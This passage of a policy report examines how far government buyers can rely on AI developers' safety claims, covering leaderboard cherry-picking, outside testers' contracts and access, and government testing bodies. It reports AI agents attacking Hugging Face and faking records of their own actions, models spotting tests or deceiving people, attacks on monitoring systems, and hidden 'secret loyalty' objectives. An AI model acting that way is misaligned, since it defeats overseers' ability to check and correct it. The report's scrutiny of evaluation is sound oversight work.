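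Arena disputed the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had used a simulation to estimate a gain of about 100 points for ten versions, though elsewhere their paper gives about 50 points for twenty. Arena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes come in. Both sides had a stake in the argument, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters models on it.

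Arena's objection to the simulation is a good one, since new votes should correct a lucky score. But a developer's own safety test gets no new votes after release, so if the developer picked a lucky run, the score stays in the card.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps a pre-release score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. Developers that want a public score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release, and Arena removes the model if it isn't. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired. But developers may still test several versions privately, and only they receive the results. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing to, for example, three versions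 at a time.

This evidence proves that large developers tried many versions on the leaderboard and published selected scores when the rules allowed it. It doesn't prove that a developer has hidden a failed safety test, because the leaderboard measures which answers people like. Singh and colleagues could count the versions because the contests took place on a public website. Outsiders can't count the tests a developer runs in its own laboratory, and Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

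### Effort, thresholds and deadlines

A developer can publish every result and still make its model look safer than it is if it doesn't try hard enough to make the model fail. An attack that works 1% of the time will usually be missed in a test with one attempt, but it has a 14% chance of working at least once in 15 attempts. The incentive to try hard depends on the test. Extra effort on a coding benchmark may bring a better score and more customers, while extra effort on a test of whether the model can help to build a weapon may lead to costly safeguards and a later launch. Results can also mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

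Honest mistakes in the set-up also matter. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on health questions 19 days after release because it had run the tests with the wrong configuration. Anthropic corrected an earlier card, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, within two days, including charts that gave the wrong name for the version tested. The companies deserve credit for listing such corrections, but an agency that saved the first copy of a card still has the old numbers.

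Developers also decide which results count as dangerous. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run a campaign to manipulate people, a version without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to be informative and the targets were simulated people. Those are reasonable grounds, but the company that set the threshold, ran the test and interpreted the score also wanted to release the model.

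Under SB 53, developers must follow the thresholds in their published frameworks, but they choose those thresholds and can change them as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

Developers evaluate the safety of their own models under commercial pressure. Singh and colleagues recount how Google took first place on the leaderboard on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November and regained it the next day. There is no sign that either company cut a safety test short to do this. But when the lead can change within days, two more weeks of testing is a lot for a safety team to request.

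### What a pass is worth

An example with made-up numbers shows how much selective reporting can matter. Suppose vendors offer governments 1,000 AI systems, and 200 of them do not meet the buyer's requirement. An honest test passes 10% of the bad systems and 95% of the good ones, or 20 bad systems and 760 good ones. A system that passes therefore has a 2.6% chance (20 ÷ 780) of being bad.

Now suppose that vendors suppress half of all failing results and show the buyer a pass instead, perhaps after changing the questions and trying again. Of the 180 bad systems that failed, 90 now appear to have passed, as do 20 of the 40 good ones. The chance that a passing system is bad rises to 110 ÷ 890, or about 12%, which is nearly five times what it was, even though the test itself is no worse.

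This can happen without anyone falsifying a result. If each vendor ran the test eight times and reported only the best run, 57% of the bad systems would pass at least once, assuming each run's errors were independent of the others. The risk would again be about 12%.

The false pass causes the damage, so withholding a result is less harmful if the buyer notices that it is missing. In this example, 180 of the 220 systems that fail an honest test are bad, so if a vendor is hiding a failure, there is an 82% chance that its system is bad. An agency should name the tests it wants to see and treat a missing result as a failure unless the vendor has a good explanation.

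A second honest test can reduce the risk that a passing system is bad. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first test, it passes only 2 of the 20 bad systems that passed the first and 722 of the 760 good ones, so the risk falls from 2.6% to about 0.3%. But if it misses the same problems as the first, it passes all 20 bad systems.

| Evidence the buyer has | Bad systems that pass | Good systems that pass | Chance that a passing system is bad |
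|---|---|---|---|
| One honest pass | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| One pass, when vendors turn half of all failures into passes | 110 | 780 | 12.4% |
| The same, then an honest pass with unrelated errors | 11 | 741 | 1.5% |
| Two honest passes with unrelated errors | 2 | 722 | 0.3% |
| Two honest passes with the same errors | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |

Most real pairs of tests probably fall between the last two rows. The results also depend on the starting assumption that 20% of the systems on offer are bad. If half were bad, which is plausible for a new kind of product, one honest pass would leave a 9.5% risk that the system is bad.

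### Which claims to accept

A buyer can accept a developer's claim without much checking if the claim hurts the developer or if a lie would be easy to catch. Claims that help sell the model need support from someone else, in proportion to how much the purchase depends on them. A developer's word that a new model makes fewer factual errors than the old one is enough to draw up a shortlist, but not to let a chatbot answer claimants without a caseworker.

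| Developer's claim | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
| The model supports these languages and has these intended uses | Accept it, and try the languages the agency needs |
| The new model is worse than the old one at a particular task | Accept it |
| The new model makes fewer factual errors than the old one | Use it for a shortlist, then test both on benefits questions |
| The model resists hidden instructions in documents | Look for an outside result, and ask how many attempts the attackers had |
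| The model is below the developer's threshold for dangerous abilities | Look for an outside assessment of both the test and the threshold |
| Testing found no serious problems | Ask for a list of every test, including repeated and abandoned runs |
| A chatbot built on the model will explain benefits correctly | Get evidence from the finished chatbot, because the developer has none |
| The reseller's copy behaves like the model in the card | Get evidence from the reseller's service, unless the developer runs it |

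The agency can check some of these claims itself by asking the model a few hundred well-chosen questions. But it has to depend on specialists to test for dangerous abilities, since a welfare department, for example, shouldn't be testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent. Most of these specialists can examine an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access.

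## On whose terms do outside testers examine frontier models?

Developers choose which outsiders see a model before release, what those people may do with it and when they must stop. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but researchers who do so uninvited may lose their accounts or face legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

The welfare agency reads in a system card that an outside organisation tested the model, but it doesn't see the contract behind the test. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as one-off deals whose terms the public rarely sees, and say that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. OpenAI published parts of its contracts in November 2025, so outsiders can judge its terms better than those of most other developers.

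### From invitation to publication

An outside evaluation usually begins with the developer's own staff. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that internal teams assess what a model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough, and that outsiders can support both stages "where appropriate". The developer decides what is appropriate, so it can decide that a model needs no outside test.

A developer that wants an outside test picks a subject, such as hacking, and invites a tester. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three very different kinds of work that system cards can call "external testing". In an independent evaluation, the tester applies its own methods to the model. In a methodology review, outsiders read the developer's methods and results and recommend changes. OpenAI chose a review for its open-weight model gpt-oss because few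 organisations outside the big laboratories could have repeated its experiments. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in a survey. Only an independent evaluation comes close to a third-party test, so an agency should find out which kind a card describes.

The tester signs a non-disclosure agreement before getting access. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave testers early versions of the model and some of its own results. Some testers also got versions with fewer safeguards, or could read the model's written reasoning. Where a tester needed it, OpenAI agreed not to retain data from the tests, which helps keep the questions secret from the developer.

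Testers have to guard the developer's secrets. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, sets out its rules in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating that model can see what it writes. Staff may not use non-public information to comment on a developer. METR also warns them that confirming they *don't* have access to something can give information away. An agency that asked METR whether it was testing a particular model would presumably get no answer.

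After testing, the tester writes up its findings and the developer reviews the draft. The developer usually puts a summary in the system card. The tester may also publish a longer report, as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have done for OpenAI models after OpenAI reviewed the drafts. Apollo tests models for deception, and Irregular tests them for hacking ability.

### What OpenAI's contracts allow

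Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, everything a tester produces in the job and the terms of the contract count as OpenAI's confidential information. The tester may use its findings for research, teaching and academic publication, but only if the use isn't commercial and OpenAI has approved the text in writing beforehand.

OpenAI says it reviews these texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Those grounds are reasonable, but the clause it published doesn't limit the review to them, and the excerpts set no deadline for a decision. OpenAI could take months to approve a report that was ready on launch day without breaching the terms it has published.

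The outputs of a "non-public model" are confidential, and the definition covers any version or snapshot that OpenAI hasn't released by the time the tester wants to publish. Testers often work on early snapshots, and sometimes on versions without safeguards that OpenAI never releases. Suppose a snapshot gives a tester detailed help with making a poison, and OpenAI fixes the problem and releases a later version. The tester would still need OpenAI's permission to publish the original answers, however long it waited. Another excerpt, apparently from a different type of agreement, ends confidentiality after two years except for trade secrets.

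These terms also make it harder for the agency to investigate for itself. A purchasing officer who asks the tester for its contract probably won't get it, and she may not be able to buy the findings either, since selling them would presumably be a commercial use.

OpenAI offers to compensate every tester with money, free use of its models, or both, though some testers decline the offer. It never makes payment depend on the result.

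### How much a tester can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels so that testers, developers and governments can describe a tester's access the same way.

| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the developer tells the tester | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
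| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning or with filters switched off | The basics, such as the model's standing instructions, its tools and a list of its safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also retrain the model on the tester's own data, and see how likely it was to choose each word | More detail, such as how the developer ran its own tests and how many cases it used | A model that is much more capable than the last |
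| AL3, "white-box" | Examine and alter the model's internal workings | Full internal test reports and transcripts | A very large jump in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The access level matters most when a tester finds nothing. If a tester at AL1 gets a model to explain how to attack a power grid, the finding stands, whatever else the tester couldn't see. But if the model refuses every time, it might still answer after slight retraining, which a tester at AL2 could try. Testers with deeper access can also correct false alarms, because they have more context for a strange result.

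Developers have reason to be cautious about giving outside testers access. Charnock and colleagues note that someone with grey-box access may work out details of a model's design, and that a leaked list of weaknesses would help attackers. They argue that developers can manage most of this risk with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and testing on the developer's premises.

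Time is often the tighter limit. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. Outside testers had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo was concerned that Sonnet 4.5 might have shown low rates of deception because it recognised the tests, and a few days is very little time to build tests that a model can't recognise.

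The developer may keep changing the model during a longer test. A tester that starts a month before release has time to be thorough but may be examining a model noticeably different from the product. This makes it harder to satisfy both the third and fifth independence assumptions, enough time and the right version. The obvious solution is to test early and then repeat the most important tests on the final version, but few testers can do that in a week.

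### Standards for access

Two documents from 2025 try to set minimum terms for outside testing. One is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations. Its authors include staff of METR, Epoch AI and Transluce, all of which test models themselves. AEF-1 sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, covering access, independence and transparency. It requires that testers have enough access to assess the characteristics they are evaluating.

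That principle is sensible, because testing whether a chatbot gives medical advice requires less access than testing whether a model hides its abilities. But Charnock and colleagues point out that AEF-1 doesn't specify when each form of access is necessary. A developer and a tester could disagree about what is "sufficient" and both cite the standard. The Forum also has no power over a developer that ignores it. A tester can refuse a job that offers worse terms, but the developer may then find a less demanding tester or go without outside testing.

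The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has more force. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, and Meta refused. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to their own staff. The two main exceptions let a developer skip the outside test if its model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

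The developer first decides for itself whether either exception applies, and the second could easily become common while there are so few qualified testers. Still, this is the closest thing to a general duty of outside testing that any major AI company has accepted.

Charnock and colleagues report that the Code calls for "appropriate" access and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The week that testers had with Claude Sonnet 4 would be a quarter of that. The Code otherwise leaves "appropriate" open, allowing for "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as AL1, AL2 and AL3. Under that interpretation, a developer could meet the Code for some models by letting testers do little more than ask questions.

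*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which is about testers who work inside a company, recommends that contracts cover access, handling of information, conflicts of interest and legal protection for the tester. It accepts that a developer may need to supervise testers and restrict their notes, but warns that too much control over notes and records can undermine the assessment's independence. It also suggests rotating testers so that none grows too close to a company over repeated jobs.

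### What METR insists on

Testers also set their own terms, and METR publishes more of them than most. It takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It accepts large amounts of free access to their models, and it promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. This goes further than OpenAI's rule that pay must not depend on results. Pooled funds of the kind proposed in Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* could help testers with fewer donors decline developers' money too, but they wouldn't oblige developers to give testers access.

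METR has also been negotiating for more control over publication. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the terms it obtained for a study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their owners' knowledge. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies could decide which of their secrets METR might reveal, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole and received a draft a week before publication for information only. METR notes that some earlier agreements required it to submit reports for approval.

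Any of the companies could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal. None of the four did, but if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn because it disliked what METR was finding, readers of the report would not know. METR offered this option to get companies to take part, and it may have been necessary the first time. A buyer should not treat a company's absence from such a report as neutral, but can't treat it as evidence of a hidden problem either, because the company may never have been asked.

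In another approach, Anthropic wrote its own assessment and METR criticised it in public. Anthropic issued a risk report in August 2026, and METR published reviews of two sections in its *Updates* in October and November. The agency can read both the report and the reviews, which is better than a summary in a system card, but the reviews came two months or more after the report.

### FrontierMath: a benchmark with a silent sponsor

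The worst documented failure of disclosure involved FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI released in November 2024. Epoch did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch then added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support.

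Some of the mathematicians who had written problems for Epoch learned only afterwards that OpenAI had funded the work. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said its contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions but had promised verbally not to train on them, and Epoch was holding back a set of problems for its own checks.

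There is no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But it had commissioned the questions, held most of the answers and run the test itself, so the 25% announced in December was a first-party result. Anyone who heard that figure at the time could reasonably have thought that o3 had taken a test written by an outside body and kept secret from OpenAI. Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. The gap doesn't prove cheating, because OpenAI had used more computing power and a different selection of problems, and the released model was not the one it had tested in December. Those differences are reason enough not to apply the December score to the released model.

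Buyers could not have discovered this problem from the published paper. Epoch was a respected group doing careful work, and the restriction was in a contract that outsiders could not read. An agency that relies on a benchmark should ask who paid for it and who has the answers, and get the reply in writing.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each gave the other access with some safeguards relaxed, and they published their findings at the same time in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3.

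OpenAI and Anthropic each reported faults in the other's models. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual errors, while its own reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, but o3 behaved well in comparison.

Few other testers are as skilled as these two companies, and neither depends on the other for income. In ISO/IEC's terms, though, a competitor can be independent without being impartial. Each company gains customers if the other looks unsafe. Each also knew that the other was about to publish a report on it, which gave it a reason to soften its criticism. Nobody can tell from the reports how far these opposing pressures cancelled out.

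The models were also already on sale, so the exercise couldn't affect whether either company released them. Access still depended on goodwill. That summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service, but said OpenAI could still use the model for safety tests. A buyer can use results like these as a second opinion on a model, but can't count on the companies to repeat the exercise for the next one.

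### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation of the incident is the most detailed public record of an outsider working on a developer's terms, largely because its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes those terms at length.

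METR agreed its investigation of OpenAI's agents directly with OpenAI on 29 July, a day after publishing its own proposal for how such investigations should run. No regulator or customer commissioned the work. The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour, six resembling those in METR's proposal and one added by OpenAI. It did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI initially gave METR two days. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had estimated a full investigation could take weeks or months.

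#### What METR could examine

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices. They couldn't use the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly either, so they asked for data and OpenAI decided what to supply.

OpenAI first gave METR about 80 transcripts of agents at work and soon added about 200 more. To check how complete this set was, METR took a random sample of messages that the agents had sent one another. It found 15 about the attack and could trace only three of them to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It invited METR back twice, for six days in all, and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts. A final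 check suggested that the agents in this larger set accounted for well over 95% of the activity.

The extra visits changed the findings. METR learned only on the third visit that some agents had faked entries in the records of their own actions. If METR had stopped after the two days in the original plan, its report would have left this out.

OpenAI also controlled how fast METR could work. The three researchers couldn't read so much text, so they had OpenAI's models search it, and OpenAI set the number of tokens (fragments of words) that the models could process per minute. It raised this limit from 40 million on the first visit to 400 million on the third. If an average transcript had 5 million tokens, one search of all 1,300 would have taken about 2 hours 40 minutes at the lower limit and 16 minutes at the higher one. METR ran twelve such searches, which at the lower limit would have taken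 more than 32 hours of a two-day visit.

One of the models METR used for this, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself played a small part in the incident. This is an unusually direct case of the seventh assumption, since a model may share the blind spots of the agents it is checking. METR warned that its AI assistants were often unreliable.

#### Who controlled the report

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the general terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. For example, it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though METR's private report had contained more than 100. The draft passed between METR and OpenAI several times before METR published it on 26 August. OpenAI published its own account at the same time, using METR's findings, but METR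 didn't see that account in advance.

METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the text noted. Such a statement is useful, and agencies could ask for one in any outside report. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what is important.

A reader commenting on LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse METR access next time. Another reader thought the team was much too small and the scope much too narrow, though others pointed out that OpenAI had twice let METR return for more data.

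The critics are mostly right when the arrangement is judged against the seven assumptions. OpenAI agreed to the tester, helped to set the questions, supplied the data and could remove text. But the findings shouldn't be dismissed, because they include facts that no company would choose to publicize. METR reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had tampered with their own records. The arrangement weakens the report mainly on the questions that METR wasn't allowed to ask.

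### Do testers soften their findings?

A tester that needs a company to grant it access has a reason to judge that company's models leniently. As a reader commented under the METR study of the four companies, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

The best evidence that this has an effect comes from METR itself. In the four-company study, it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it set itself a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which would be very useful to an agency that has to choose between models. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and this influenced how it drafted the report and handled redactions. It stands by its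 conclusions in both cases.

The first of testers' three replies is that they do publish serious criticism. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and another three attacking OpenAI's, and it reported new weaknesses in both. In May 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company, because the model deceived people so often. Anthropic published that advice in its system card, although it released a later version of the model. These cases show that serious criticism can be published, but outsiders can't tell how much goes unpublished because they see only the reports that come out.

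Refusing payment is the second reply, and it is a good answer to concerns about financial dependence. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It could have paid for $400,000 of credits with less than 1% of that, so OpenAI had little financial leverage over it. But METR still depended on OpenAI for the transcripts, which it could not have bought from anyone else.

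OpenAI's published clause allows it to review drafts for more than secrets and factual errors, and its review in August also went beyond these. METR corrected errors in its report and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Some of these edits may have improved the report, but a buyer who skims a report for its main message depends heavily on emphasis and tone.

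This suggests that the better testers do not hide grave faults, but that access makes them gentler and leads them to omit minor ones. An agency should therefore take seriously any fault that an invited tester reports, and put much less weight on a report that mentions none. METR itself wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

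A government buyer can also ask to see more of a tester's findings than the public does. OpenAI's clause lets a tester share confidential findings if OpenAI agrees in writing, so a buyer could make that agreement a condition of the sale and read the full report after promising to keep it confidential. The welfare agency, buying through an integrator, probably couldn't get a frontier developer to accept this condition. A central purchasing body such as GSA would have a much better chance.

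## Are the government's own testing bodies independent?

Taxpayers fund the main government testers in the United States and Britain, so these bodies don't need a developer's money and can't lose customers over a harsh report. An agency that doubts testers invited by developers may prefer them for that reason. But they still need the developer's agreement to see an unreleased model, and they belong to governments that buy AI, promote it and bargain with the companies that make it.

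### CAISSI under three names

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside NIST after an executive order of October 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency and left out some frontier developers. In November 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

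In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to look for national security risks, such as help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, and to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. The institute got its present name after a September 2026 order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

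CAISI's best-known report, from September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick presented the report as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The findings may well be right, and outsiders can check them because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. But a body with orders to defend American AI companies isn't impartial between them and a Chinese rival. The report was also little help to an agency choosing between two American models.

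CAISI also found faults in American products. In 2025 its staff discovered two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while officials put a new executive order into effect. The Wall Street Journal first reported the pause, and Gizmodo summarised the story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

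### Executive Order 14409 and its secret framework

President Trump had signed that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It creates a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing. It gives CAISI no role by name, and the agencies in charge need only consult the Commerce Department, through the head of NIST.

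The June order lets officials share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not mention agencies that buy AI. A developer might therefore know how its model performed when a welfare agency buying it does not. A plan the administration was considering in May would have been more useful to buyers. It would have required the Pentagon to safety-test models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The June order does not require this.

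At the start of August, officials finished the voluntary framework, which sets the terms for participating developers. They planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that they had still not published it on 10 September. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the text, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on. The government soon handed over 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

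The test itself can reasonably be kept secret, because both attackers and developers could learn from published questions. It is much harder to justify hiding who takes part, how long the tests last and what happens to a model that does badly. The usual held-out test keeps the questions from the company but has public rules, whereas here the companies know rules that the buyers don't.

It is also unclear how voluntary the tests are. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. Other developers who saw this happen may not feel free to decline a request for testing.

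### Closer to the White House

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that CAISSI, a government testing body, has no permanent leader. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also CAISSI's acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story also confirms that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research.

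A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported a more formal plan, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Three senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they agree about who is gaining control.

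The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on AI risks, and it promised continued American leadership. A White House official explained the change more directly to The Information, saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. Some outsiders also think the change could bring CAISSI more prominence and money.

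This reduces CAISSI's managerial independence and so makes it a weaker source of evidence, though it may be a sensible way to run AI policy. Kratsios co-wrote the administration's 2025 plan to speed up the adoption of AI. If CAISSI found a serious fault in a model that thousands of civil servants were already using, its leaders would have to report it to someone with a reason to play it down. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute such findings. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders can't check while CAISSI publishes nothing.

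### Scale AI, the partner

CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year. METR raised commitments of about seven times that amount in six months. With so little money, CAISSI needs outside help, and some of it comes from Scale AI, a San Francisco company that mainly supplies training data to AI developers.

In February 2025 the institute made Scale the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on its behalf. FedScoop reported that developers could have Scale test a model once and then choose whether to share the results with government institutes. This allows the same selective reporting as on Chatbot Arena.

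The partnership's first benchmark is DualChem, which Scale released on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. A high accuracy score can therefore mean that a model is both more useful and more dangerous, because a model that answers more chemistry questions correctly and rarely refuses can give more help to someone who wants to poison people.

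The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale says it has kept the questions from the models. Those are good signs. Scale's business still gives it several reasons to care about the results:

- Its customers have included OpenAI, Google and Meta, whose models it may have to criticise.
- Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, without voting rights, and hired its chief executive. Meta competes with most of the other developers whose models Scale tests.
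- Scale sells AI to the government as well. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired it to lead Thunderforge, a project to use AI agents in military planning.

Scale's agreement with CAISSI lets the government contribute staff and facilities but not pay Scale. Scale presumably expects to benefit in other ways, and its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could easily build more tests in any field the government cares about. This doesn't show that DualChem is biased. But an agency that sees CAISSI's name on the benchmark should know that a company with these interests built it, and should ask how Scale separates the people who write secret test questions from those who write training data for developers.

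### Britain's institute and the Pentagon's test office

The UK AI Security Institute is better funded and more open than CAISI. It has about $80 million a year, according to the Associated Press, and publishes research and free testing software. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But that report covered industry-wide trends, so it was little help in choosing between products.

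The government created the UK's AI Security Institute in 2023 without an Act of Parliament, as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute has tested unreleased models by agreement with their developers. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its parent department is also a customer of Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. The department signed an agreement with Anthropic on the day of the name change to explore the use of Claude in public services, and in January 2026 it chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for the government's website.

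The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has much stronger protection. Congress created the post in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms them. By law, the director can take findings to the defense secretary without anyone else's approval, see any Pentagon records needed for the work, and report to Congress every year. A major weapons programme can't go into full production until the director has reported on its tests. The manufacturer's staff can take part in those tests only to the extent that they would support the weapon in combat.

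| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | Pentagon's operational test office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive decision | Executive decision | Act of Congress |
| Money | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year | Separate line in the president's budget |
| Access | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Legal right to Pentagon records |
| Publication | Paused in June 2026 | Regular reports, with some findings held back | Annual report to Congress, with a public version |
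| Power to delay a product | None of its own | None | Full production has to wait for its report |

The statute protects the director's right to report to Congress, but it did not stop Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth from cutting the office to 46 staff, about half its previous size, and ending its contractor support in May 2025. With half the people, the office must examine fewer weapons or examine each less closely. It also deals only with military systems, so it can serve as a model for civilian AI testing but cannot directly help a welfare agency.

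### The government as an interested party

Suppose the benefits chatbot tells some people who qualify that they probably don't. If they never apply, the government saves money. A government tester therefore has much less reason to look for this kind of error, though it has strong reason to check whether the chatbot leaks data to a foreign power.

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, make a more alarming version of this argument. They worry about hidden objectives, such as a "secret loyalty" that leads a model to favour a particular person or group whenever it can. The executive branch would want to catch a model loyal to its developer or to China, but it has no such incentive to look for loyalty to the executive branch itself. Every body now in a position to evaluate frontier models for the US government is part of that branch.

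The executive branch also has plenty of influence over developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. Other departments license chip exports and can bring antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues add that a company that expects faster approval or a better contract may bias its model without being asked.

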